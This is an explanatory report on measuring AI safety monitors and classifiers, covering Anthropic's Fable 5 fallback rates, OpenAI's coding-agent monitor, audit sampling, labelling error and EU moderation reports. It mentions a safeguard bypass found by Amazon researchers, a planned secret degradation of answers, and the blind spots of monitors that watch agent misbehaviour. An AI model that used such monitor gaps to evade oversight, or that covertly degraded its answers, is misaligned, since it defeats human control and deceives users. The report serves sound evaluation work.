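The safeguards also made the model harder to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The resulting benchmark scores partly measure the classifiers and the weaker Opus 4.8.

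### Where the 0.05% comes from

Some press reports gave a figure far below 5%. *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, a Developments Today summary of a Fast Company article, cites Anthropic as saying that fallbacks affect about 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't contain this number.

Both figures could be correct, because one is a share of queries and the other is a share of sessions. If 5% of sessions contain one fallback each and fallbacks affect 0.05% of queries, the average session must have 100 queries. That is plausible for an agent that works on a program for hours, but not for ordinary chat.

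Another possible source of the press figure is Anthropic's earlier research on Constitutional Classifiers, which are monitors trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it reported a refusal rate of exactly 0.05% for the successor. If the press figure comes from this research, it describes a system older than Fable 5, whose biology safeguards Anthropic deliberately made much broader.

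Researchers can obtain such refusal rates without labelling anything as harmful or harmless, by counting every refusal as a false alarm on the assumption that nearly all users are harmless. The 0.05% figure is therefore a good upper limit on the share of all conversations that are false alarms, but a poor guide to precision. Suppose the successor ran in segment A and flagged 500 of the million conversations. 18% of its alerts would be real if its hit rate were 90%, but only 2% if it were 10%. To learn about misses, Anthropic had to rely on people who deliberately attacked the system.

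A third figure, 0.03%, refers to a different safeguard. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic initially planned to secretly weaken Fable's answers when users appeared to be developing advanced language models, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that the affected traffic would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

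That detail matters more than the average. If those organisations accounted for 0.1% of traffic and received all the interventions, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users with 1% of traffic, it would still affect 3% of their requests, a hundred times the published rate.

After protests, Anthropic replaced the secret measure with a visible fallback within two days. According to Developments Today, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be broader than a hidden one because attackers can probe it more easily. If so, the false-alarm rate for the same requests depends partly on whether users can see the alerts.

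### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. According to secondary accounts of a footnote to the announcement, fallbacks of all kinds fell by 67% on the chat service Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (an agent for office work), 17% on the coding tool Claude Code, and 7% on the Claude Platform, which developers use to build their own software.

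If only biology fallbacks changed, these numbers reveal how large a share of fallbacks biology had caused before:

biology's earlier share = fall in all fallbacks ÷ fall in biology fallbacks

For Claude.ai this gives 67 ÷ 85, or 79%. The calculation assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% in every product, that other fallbacks stayed the same, and that users sent the same mix of requests in both periods or test runs.

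It is doubtful that the 85% fall applies to all biology fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new safeguards fire 85% less often for *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about research still fall back. If the 85% applies only to the benign requests, biology fallbacks as a whole fell by less, and their earlier share was larger. Biology can't have caused more than 100% of the fallbacks on Claude.ai, so biology fallbacks there must have fallen by at least 67%. The table shows the implied shares for falls of 67% and 85%, assuming the same fall in every product.

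| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's earlier share if its fallbacks fell by 85% | If they fell by 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 100% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 82% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 25% |
| Claude Platform | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The fall in biology fallbacks may well have differed between products, because elementary questions are probably more common in chat than in specialised software built on the Claude Platform. If so, biology fallbacks fell less on the Platform than on Claude.ai, and their earlier share on the Platform could have been above 10%.

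The contrast between chat and coding would probably remain after such corrections, but it isn't evidence that dangerous biology requests are more common in chat. Biology could account for most fallbacks on Claude.ai because many people there ask about their health, and for only a small share on Claude Code because the cybersecurity classifier flags so much ordinary programming. Comparing how often biology fallbacks occurred would also require each product's total fallback rate, but the launch figure is an average across all products.

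We also can't tell from the 85% reduction whether the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 biology fallbacks had involved dangerous requests. The 150 fallbacks left after the reduction could include all 10 of those requests, or only five. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research biology, but it didn't publish a hit rate.

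### When the monitor changes but the users don't

The August update was one of several changes to Fable's safeguards within three months.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More alerts on harmless coding requests |
| 6 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
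| September | New cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |

A graph of the flag rate over this period would mostly show the effects of Anthropic's decisions, which a reader could easily mistake for a rise and fall in misuse.

The flag rate rose in July because the monitor had become stricter, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more routine coding and debugging. The company calls this a safety margin, meaning that it deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

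The September change also altered what counts as an event. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards tried to prevent, so an alert on such a search would now be a false alarm rather than a hit. The base rate therefore falls even if users send the same requests.

Anthropic says in one place that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and in another that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different quantities, because interventions also include true positives. The percentages would match if true positives had fallen by the same proportion, or if nearly all interventions had been false positives to begin with.

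Comparisons between models have the same problem. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. A higher flag rate on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 therefore wouldn't show that Fable 5.1 attracts more attackers.

Different segments may run different versions of a classifier on the same day. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that the August biology classifier went live first on Anthropic's own services and would reach Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and other outside platforms later. In between, a comparison of Claude.ai with Bedrock would have mixed differences between the classifiers with differences between the users.

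The same help page describes several ways in which the handling of alerts affects their number:

- After a fallback, an Opus model answers the rest of the conversation, so later requests can't trigger Fable's classifiers unless the user switches back.
- If the user does switch back, the original request is still part of the conversation and may trigger another alert. One request can then count several times.
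- The classifiers also read files, web pages and search results, so an alert may concern text that the user never wrote.
- Developers who use the programming interface have to turn on fallbacks themselves. Otherwise the request simply stops, and a count of fallbacks could leave it out.

Alert rates can also change because users adapt. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research, and researchers who follow that advice will take their requests elsewhere. Biology alerts would then become rarer even if the classifier stayed the same.

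### The bias from checking only flagged items

Developers can learn more by having people review the alerts. If reviewers examine all 10,089 flagged conversations in segment A and confirm 90 as real events, precision is 0.9%. The developer can then calculate the false-alarm rate almost exactly, because nearly every conversation is harmless. Dividing the 9,999 false alarms by about a million conversations gives a rate of 1%.

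The hit rate, however, remains unknown. The reviewers have found 90 events, but those could be 90 of 100 or 90 of 10,000.

| Real events in A | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 90% | 1.00% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 1.00% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% | 1.01% | 0.9 |

If there were 10,000 real events, a flagged conversation would be slightly less likely than average to contain one, and the developer would have found more by reviewing conversations at random. So the developer can't tell whether an alert carries any information at all without also reviewing conversations the monitor didn't flag.

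Reviewing a few unflagged conversations can make matters worse if the developer then treats all reviewed conversations as one sample. Suppose reviewers examine every flagged conversation in A and 1,000 unflagged ones. The monitor missed 10 of the segment's 100 real events, and those 10 are among about 990,000 unflagged conversations, so the reviewers will almost certainly find none of them. The hit rate in the reviewed sample is then 90 out of 90, or 100%, instead of 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 9,999 out of 10,999, or 91%, instead of 1%.

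Medical researchers call this verification bias, which occurs when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive. Evaluators correct for this bias by weighting each reviewed item according to its chance of selection, which requires a random sample of unflagged traffic.

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities) and language-model development block before the model answers. It justifies this by saying that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. If that means the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags, a low rate doesn't show that most of the charged requests are harmful. Whether the charges are fair depends on precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches every harmful request and flags only one harmless request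 in 10,000. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, about ten out of eleven charges would still fall on harmless requests.

### Zero alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents its staff use. The company has reported that, over tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts were caused by deliberate tests. The overall rate of moderate alerts is therefore at most about 1 in 10,000 runs, and the rate outside tests must be lower.

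The absence of alerts at the highest level is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms at that level. If it raised one in every million harmless runs, ten million such runs would produce about ten. But a monitor that couldn't recognise severe misbehaviour would also produce no alerts at that level.

The zero is more reassuring if the monitor's hit rate is high. If the monitor catches 90% of severe events, each independently of the others, it would miss two out of two only 1% of the time, so the runs probably contained no more than one. At a hit rate of 10%, 28 severe events would still have a 5% chance of all passing without an alert, and at 1%, almost 300 would have the same chance. Estimating the hit rate from the zero would require knowing how many severe events there were.

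OpenAI also points to agreement between the monitor and reports from staff. These reports are useful because staff can notice incidents that the monitor missed, but they tend to notice the same kinds of incidents that are easy for the monitor to detect. Suppose there were 100 real incidents, 20 of them blatant, such as a deleted database, and 80 subtle. Staff report all the blatant incidents and none of the subtle ones, while the monitor flags 19 of the blatant incidents and 8 of the subtle ones. The monitor then flags 95% of the incidents that staff reported, but only 27% of all incidents.

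A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations would also fail here. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many animals in a second catch are marked. Applied to incidents, the method multiplies the number that staff reported by the number that the monitor correctly flagged, then divides by the number in both groups. The estimate is 20 × 27 ÷ 19, or about 28 incidents, when there were actually 100. The method assumes that incidents noticed by staff are no more likely than others to trigger an alert, which is unlikely when staff reports and alerts both depend on how blatant an incident was.

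Deliberate tests are more promising, because the testers know how many incidents they created. If they planted 50 and the monitor flagged 45, the hit rate for planted incidents is 90%. Calculating this rate requires a record of every test, not just those that triggered alerts. Even a complete record covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers thought of, which may be easier to detect than what an agent would do on its own.

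## Sampling audits: estimating each segment's scores when events are rare

In a sampling audit, people label a random selection of flagged and unflagged items to estimate how many events a monitor missed. This is the most direct way to get hit and false-alarm rates for each segment. But where events are very rare, the audit needs a very large number of labels, and even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the result.

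### The audit step by step

1. The auditor splits each segment's items into flagged and unflagged ones, for a fixed period and a single version of the monitor.
2. The auditor draws random samples from both groups. Unflagged items with scores just below the threshold get a higher chance of selection, but every item keeps some chance.
3. Reviewers label the sampled items in mixed order, without seeing the score or whether the monitor raised an alert.
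4. Each labelled item receives a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. An item with a chance of 1 in 50 stands for 50 items.
5. The auditor adds up the weights:

hit rate = weight of flagged events ÷ weight of all events

false-alarm rate = weight of flagged harmless items ÷ weight of all harmless items

The weights remove the bias that comes from checking mostly flagged items. Blind labelling matters because reviewers tend to agree with a verdict they can see, which makes the monitor look better than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own audit, where the labelling form showed the verdict of the automated judge being tested.

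Sampling separately from different groups, or strata, can make an audit's estimates much less variable. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a program that finds paragraphs about wages in records of talks with firms. Compared with random sampling, taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten strata and weighting them reduced the spread of the hit-rate estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. The spread of the precision estimate fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

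### Ten misses among 989,911 conversations

In segment A of the invented example, the monitor's true hit rate is 90%, with 90 hits and 10 misses. The misses are among 989,911 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 of them on average. Suppose reviewers check this sample and every alert, confirming the 90 hits. Nine times out of ten, they will find no misses in the sample and estimate the hit rate at 100%. If they find one, it counts as 99 misses when scaled up to all unflagged conversations, and the estimate drops to 48%.

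Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the cost grows when an auditor samples at random from all traffic:

labels needed = hit rate × (1 − hit rate) ÷ (base rate × standard error²)

Estimating a hit rate of 90% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 720 labels in segment C, 36,000 in B and 360,000 in A. Accuracy takes far fewer labels to estimate because the number needed doesn't depend on the base rate, but it is much less useful.

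### The rule of three and exact intervals

If an audit finds no misses, we can still estimate an upper limit on how common they are. If a share p of the items are misses, the chance of finding none among n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This chance is 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 10,000 unflagged conversations contain no events, the limit is 0.03%, so there could be up to 297 misses in segment A. The hit rate is then at least 90 ÷ 387, or 23%. This estimate is very imprecise, but it is enough to show that the alerts carry information, because with a false-alarm rate of 1% the likelihood ratio is at least 23. Even 1,000 unflagged conversations without an event would be enough, since they would limit the misses to about 2,970, and the likelihood ratio would be at least 2.9.

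When reviewers do find events, the auditor can use an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval. It leaves out any rate at which a result as high as the observed one, or one as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. For an observed hit rate of 90%, the intervals are:

| Events caught | Exact 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
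| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

For zero events, the upper end of this interval is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The software toolbox *meval* uses Wilson intervals for such rates. For 9 of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. This is narrower than the exact interval, but Wilson intervals can have coverage below 95%, which exact intervals never do.

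Both kinds of interval assume independent items with equal chances of selection. For a weighted sample, an auditor can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the labelled items and recalculates the result. If one account contributed many conversations, the auditor should redraw whole accounts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly redraws whole scientific papers, because each supplied many pairs of review comments. If the sample contains no misses, the bootstrap can't show the uncertainty in the hit rate, because every redrawn sample also has a hit rate of 100%.

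### Sampling by score

Most misses probably have fairly high scores. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier for the invented monitor, nine of the ten misses in segment A are among the 90,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. The table compares four ways of choosing 10,000 unflagged conversations, again on the assumption that reviewers check all alerts.

| Unflagged conversations reviewed | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimated number of misses | 95% upper limit on misses if reviewers find none |
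|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 0.1 | 31 | 297 |
| 5,000 from the top 90,000 and 5,000 from the rest | 0.5 | 18 | 540 |
| 9,000 from the top 90,000 and 1,000 from the rest | 0.9 | 31 | 2,700 |
| The 10,000 just below the threshold | 4 | No valid estimate | No limit |

The even split is best for estimating the number of misses. It is close to the split given by a rule that *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) adopts from earlier work. The rule makes an unflagged item's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its probability of being an event. Conversations in the top 90,000 are about 90 times as likely to be events as the rest, so under this rule they should have about 9.5 times the chance of selection. The 9,000-to-1,000 split finds more misses, but its estimate is no better than the random sample's, because a single miss found among the low scores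 would count as 900 misses.

The last column follows from the rule of three, which for a weighted sample becomes three times the largest weight. Concentrating the sample on high scores therefore makes the guaranteed limit worse, even when it improves the estimate. In the last row, most conversations have no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for them.

Sampling by score can fail badly if a new attack technique gets very low scores. Suppose 200 further events lie outside the top 90,000, so the true hit rate is only 30%. The random sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 67% for the even split and 20% for the 9,000-to-1,000 split. The 10,000 conversations just below the threshold would include none.

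Poms and colleagues studied image categories that make up at most 0.1% of a dataset. Their method alternates between sampling and using the new labels to recalibrate the scores, and it needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. It samples only the highest-scoring images, widening the range with each round. This may undercount misses, which they accept because it greatly reduces random error. This trade-off may suit photographs of rare plants, but attackers try to get low scores, so an audit of a misuse monitor should always include some low-scoring traffic.

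*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has used for over a year to estimate the daily share of views that go to forbidden content. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The constant lets even items with very low scores enter the sample.

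This system measures only a base rate, but if a developer also recorded whether the monitor had flagged each sampled item, the same weights would give the monitor's hit rate too. Pinterest uses one daily sample to report on many segments, such as countries or parts of the app. This works less well for small segments. A random sample of 10,000 from A, B and C together would include about 18 accounts from C, and only one of those would be a real event. C needs its own sample, and because it has only 2,000 accounts, reviewers could check all of them.

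### When labelling errors outnumber events

Suppose reviewers recognise every real event but also wrongly label 0.5% of harmless conversations as events. Among 10,000 random conversations from segment A, they would report about 51 events, only one of them real. The measured base rate would be 0.51% instead of 0.01%. Labelling more conversations wouldn't correct this error, because false events would increase in proportion to real ones.

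When events are rare, reviewers' false positives matter far more than their misses. If reviewers overlooked 10% of real events, the measured base rate would be only 10% too low. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true base rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the reported events false. They label content with a language model, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and design its instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

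If the labellers' error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the result:

true base rate = (measured base rate − labellers' false-positive rate) ÷ (labellers' hit rate − labellers' false-positive rate)

This is the same calculation as estimating a base rate from a monitor's flag rate, with the labellers in place of the monitor. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the calculation for language models that grade other models' answers, along with a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about the grader's errors.

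The correction works in segment A only if the auditor knows the labellers' false-positive rate almost exactly. If the true rate were 0.49% and the auditor assumed 0.5%, the corrected base rate would be about 0%. If the true rate were 0.5% and the auditor assumed 0.49%, the corrected base rate would be 0.02%, twice the true base rate. The auditor would have to test the labellers on about two million harmless items to estimate their false-positive rate with a standard error of half the base rate.

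Several recent studies ran into this problem at much higher event rates:

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating one of its judge's error rates on a film dataset. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.
- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative results to zero. Its classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs of comments, so any measured rate below 3.2% becomes zero. A reader could easily mistake such a zero for evidence that there were no events.
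- *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a deployed system that flagged nothing at all in one set of conversations. The correction can't recover the number of events from a measured rate of zero.

A small denominator also makes the corrected rate less precise. The denominator is the labellers' own Peirce score. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1 divided by the square of that score. Labellers with a score of 0.3 therefore produce a standard error about three times as large as labellers with a score of 0.9, other things being equal.

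Fiedler also warns against using one set of error rates for every group. In a test with biology questions, a judge had a Peirce score of 0.09 when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. Using shared error rates reversed the apparent order of two models in the case study, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct order. Segments can have the same problem. If reviewers' false-positive rate is 1% in B but the auditor assumes the 0.5% measured in A, the corrected estimate of B's base rate will be 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

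Measuring the errors separately avoids that bias but leaves more uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two groups' rates separately and estimated that they differed by between −15 and +20 percentage points, a range too wide to show which group had the higher rate.

When events are very rare, re-checking the reported events is usually better than correcting their count. The reviewers in segment A reported 51 events among 10,000 conversations, so a second reviewer has only 51 items to read. If the second reviewer had the same false-positive rate and made independent mistakes, about 0.25 false events would remain, compared with one real event. In practice more would remain, because reviewers tend to misapply the policy to the same borderline cases. Dobi and colleagues similarly send experts the reported violations that most influence an unexpected result.

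Reviewers may also make more mistakes on suspicious-looking items, which the audit oversamples. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure their labeller's errors on items drawn by the same method as the main sample.

### OpenAI's estimates of rare mental-health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a rare example of an AI company publishing estimated base rates.

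| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the shares into numbers of people. Among roughly 800 million weekly users, the shares correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

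OpenAI says these figures come from an initial analysis and may change materially, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

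OpenAI doesn't give confidence intervals or error rates for the estimates. Random sampling error could be small. For example, a sample of 100,000 users with 70 positive cases would have an exact interval of about 0.055% to 0.088%. Labelling error could be much larger. OpenAI says its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. If the system wrongly counted one user in 2,000, the true share with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be about 0.02%, or 160,000 people. If it made no false positives but found only half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million people.

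Errors also accumulate across a user's messages. If each user sent 50 messages in a week, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 messages would wrongly count about one in 2,000 users that week. The estimates are therefore good evidence that such conversations are numerous but a small share of traffic, though the exact number of people involved is much less certain.

### Partial pooling across segments

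When a developer has many small segments, partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each one separately, which is noisy, and using a single estimate for all of them, which ignores real differences. A hierarchical model does this by treating the segments' hit rates as draws from a common distribution. It moves each segment's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the segment has fewer events.

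Suppose the monitor's hit rates across many segments average 90%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A beta prior with this mean and standard deviation has the same effect as adding 35 imaginary events to each segment, 31.5 of which the monitor caught. If the monitor caught 10 of 10 real events in one segment, the pooled estimate is (10 + 31.5) ÷ (10 + 35), or 92%, which is more plausible than the raw rate of 100%.

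The same calculation can hide a serious failure. If the monitor caught only 5 of 10 events in another segment, the pooled estimate would be 81%, which looks only slightly worse than average. But if the true hit rate were 90%, the monitor would have only about a 0.2% chance of catching five or fewer. Users in that segment may write in a language the monitor handles badly, in which case results from other segments are weak evidence of how well it works there. If the monitor had caught 50 of 100 events, the pooled estimate would fall to 60%.

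Partial pooling assumes there is no prior reason to expect any particular segment to differ from the others. This is doubtful for A, B and C, which are very different kinds of traffic, but more reasonable for ten similar customer groups using one product. A model can include known differences, such as language, and then partially pool the remaining variation between segments.

Miller and colleagues apply a similar idea to the scores themselves. They model how scores are distributed among events and among harmless items in each group, then calculate the false-alarm rate, precision or ROC area from the model. In tests with simulated heart-risk data and real hospital readmissions, these estimates were generally more accurate than those from each group's data alone, particularly for small groups. But when the model wrongly left out interactions between characteristics, such as age and race, its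 estimates of the ROC area were much worse than those from each group's data alone.

To detect such failures, Miller and colleagues check how well the model predicts scores that weren't used to fit it. If a simple estimate from the group's own data does better, they recommend improving the model or using that data instead. This is sensible, but the check has little power in a segment with few events. They also found that the intervals were slightly too narrow, and they caution that pooling makes the groups' estimates depend on one another, which complicates comparisons. A developer should therefore show the raw counts next to any pooled estimate.

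### Searching for bad segments

If a developer runs independent tests on 20 equally good segments at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one segment will appear significantly different. The Holm-Bonferroni correction, which *meval* uses, limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

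*meval* also reduces the number of tests by comparing each group with a single complementary group that differs in every defining characteristic. For German-language chat, that would be traffic that is neither German nor chat. This leaves German coding and English chat out of the comparison, so a difference could come from either the language or the product.

The toolbox's two case studies show why the choice of score still matters. A skin cancer model's accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because of their base rates, but its ROC area did not differ significantly. A chest X-ray model wrongly labelled ill patients as having no finding more often in some racial groups than in others, again without significant differences in ROC area. The ROC curves for black and white patients were similar, but the common threshold fell at different points on them, so setting a separate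 threshold for each group could reduce the gap in mislabelling. The ROC areas in both studies may still have differed, because real differences can go undetected in small groups.

Developers may also want to find problem segments they hadn't thought of, such as new customers who use a coding agent in Polish. *SubROC* searches combinations of up to four conditions for groups with unusually low scores. In its main results for ROC area, a simple search returned the five worst groups in each of five datasets. These 25 groups had about 25 members each on average, barely above the minimum of 20, and only one group was still significant on separate data.

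The full method gives more weight to large groups and to those with a better balance of events and harmless items. It then tests each group on data that the search didn't use, comparing it with 1,000 random groups of the same size and balance. A further correction limits the expected share of false findings. With these safeguards, the method found five significant groups in each of four datasets, but none in the smallest, which had 690 people.

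In another test, the researchers reversed the scores of 54 people. The full method ranked this group at the top when searching by ROC area, while the simple search missed it. Searches by precision-recall area missed it even with the safeguards.

When misuse is rare, a minimum group size of 20 conversations would be pointless because nearly all groups that small would contain no events. The full method's default weights partly solve this by multiplying each group's size by its ratio of events to harmless items, which gives roughly its number of events when events are rare. Segments A, B and C therefore get almost equal weight, despite their very different sizes. But segment A has only 100 events to divide between all its groups, so a search would rarely have enough data to confirm a problem.

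### Drift signals between audits

A developer can detect some changes in a monitor's performance without labels. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train small classifiers, called probes, on a safety classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. They use one probe for items the classifier passes and another for items it blocks. The system raises an alarm if the number of suspicious verdicts rises far enough above its usual level.

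This can reveal problems that the flag rate can't. If the safety classifier misses a new kind of attack, the number of blocked items stays the same, but the first probe may detect something wrong with many of the passed items.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten attack campaigns, each with a type of harm that the probes hadn't seen in training. The system detected every campaign in all ten of its runs, but campaign material already made up 11.5% of traffic at the median alarm. If the system were equally sensitive in segment A, misuse could increase a hundredfold, to 1% of conversations, without triggering an alarm. The system also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift (16%, exact interval 9% to 25%). A simpler method that only tracked changes in the distribution of scores also detected every campaign, slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic, and raised no false alarms.

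The probes still need labels because they learn from labelled examples of the developer's policy. Their average estimate also matches the real error rate only if they are well calibrated for current traffic, which the developer can't verify without labelling some of it. After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu therefore audit a sample and update the probes. This restored performance in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, using a median of 600 labels per episode. Such small audits can work when harmful material is common, but 600 random conversations from segment A would contain only 0.06 events on average.

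A segment can change without triggering a drift signal. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in succession, two sequences ended because a new campaign triggered no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so they had no labels to show whether the campaign had done any damage. A developer who uses drift signals to decide where to send extra reviewers should therefore also label a small random sample from every segment at fixed intervals.

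## Segment reports: existing rules and a worked example

Large online platforms in the European Union already have to report how accurate their classifiers are in each language. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate for automated moderation. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break these indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. The first reports in a common format appeared in early 2026, but they are much harder to compare than readers might expect from a common format.

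### The European template

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced the format. Platforms enter accuracy, precision and recall (the hit rate) for all automated decisions together, for those taken on their own initiative, for those that followed a user's notice, and for each language. They use free-text fields to explain their method, estimate the share of views that went to forbidden content and, where possible, describe how errors vary between groups.

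According to the instructions, the three indicators cover "automatically removed content". Taken literally, this makes accuracy identical to precision and recall always 100%, so accuracy and recall add no information. If the rule were applied to segment C of the invented example, where 90 of 109 alerts are real, accuracy and precision would both be 83%, and recall would be 90 out of 90, because the missed events were not removed and so wouldn't be counted. To measure recall meaningfully, a platform has to look for violations its classifiers left online, and the instructions don't specify how.

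The template also has no row for the number of items a classifier checked, the base rate in each language, or the false-alarm rate. Platforms may mention a false-alarm rate in the free text, but they don't have to. The share of views is a rough base rate, but it covers the whole service and gives popular posts more weight.

### Facebook and TikTok compared

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first reports in this format from eight social networks. Facebook reports a recall of 52% and TikTok 94%, but the other two indicators suggest that TikTok's classifiers don't catch far more than Facebook's.

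If accuracy, precision and recall all come from the same set of items, together they reveal its base rate. For every real violation, a classifier makes (1 − recall) misses and recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision false alarms on average. All errors together make up 1 − accuracy of the items, so:

base rate = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
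|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Below 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Above 100% |

The limit for Facebook assumes that the company rounded to two decimals, as its other figures suggest.

Violations can't make up 96% of everything on TikTok, so its indicators must cover a much narrower set of items. Social Media Today's summary of TikTok's report describes the same two numbers differently. It says that automation dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions proved correct. TikTok's "recall" is therefore probably the share of *known* violations that its software handled alone. The denominator would exclude violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's figures only make sense if most of the items it counted were harmless,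 so the two recalls measure different things.

A classifier that never removed anything would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% at a base rate of 1.1%. Snapchat's three figures can't come from a single two-by-two table, because with that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least 89%. They may be averages over several classifiers. The calculation can't show which platform moderates best, but it quickly identifies figures that need an explanation.

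Comparing languages is harder still. Facebook gave figures for all 24 languages, but TikTok reported by country, contrary to the instructions, so a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. Even Facebook's precision figures for German and Maltese would be comparable only if violations were equally common in both languages. Readers could calculate each language's base rate with the formula above, but only if the platform reported accuracy to enough decimal places.

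The language figures don't add up to the total either. An item that breaks the rules equally in its German soundtrack and English subtitles counts under both languages, while an item that breaks them only through its images isn't counted under any language. Outsiders can't fill these gaps from the EU's public database of moderation decisions, because the DSA doesn't require platforms to report the language of moderated content, as *Trading nuance for scale?* points out.

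### Targets and appeals

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) also criticises the DSA, because platforms must report the accuracy they achieved but need not declare a target beforehand, so no result can count as a failure. The paper is purely theoretical, and all three authors work at Meta.

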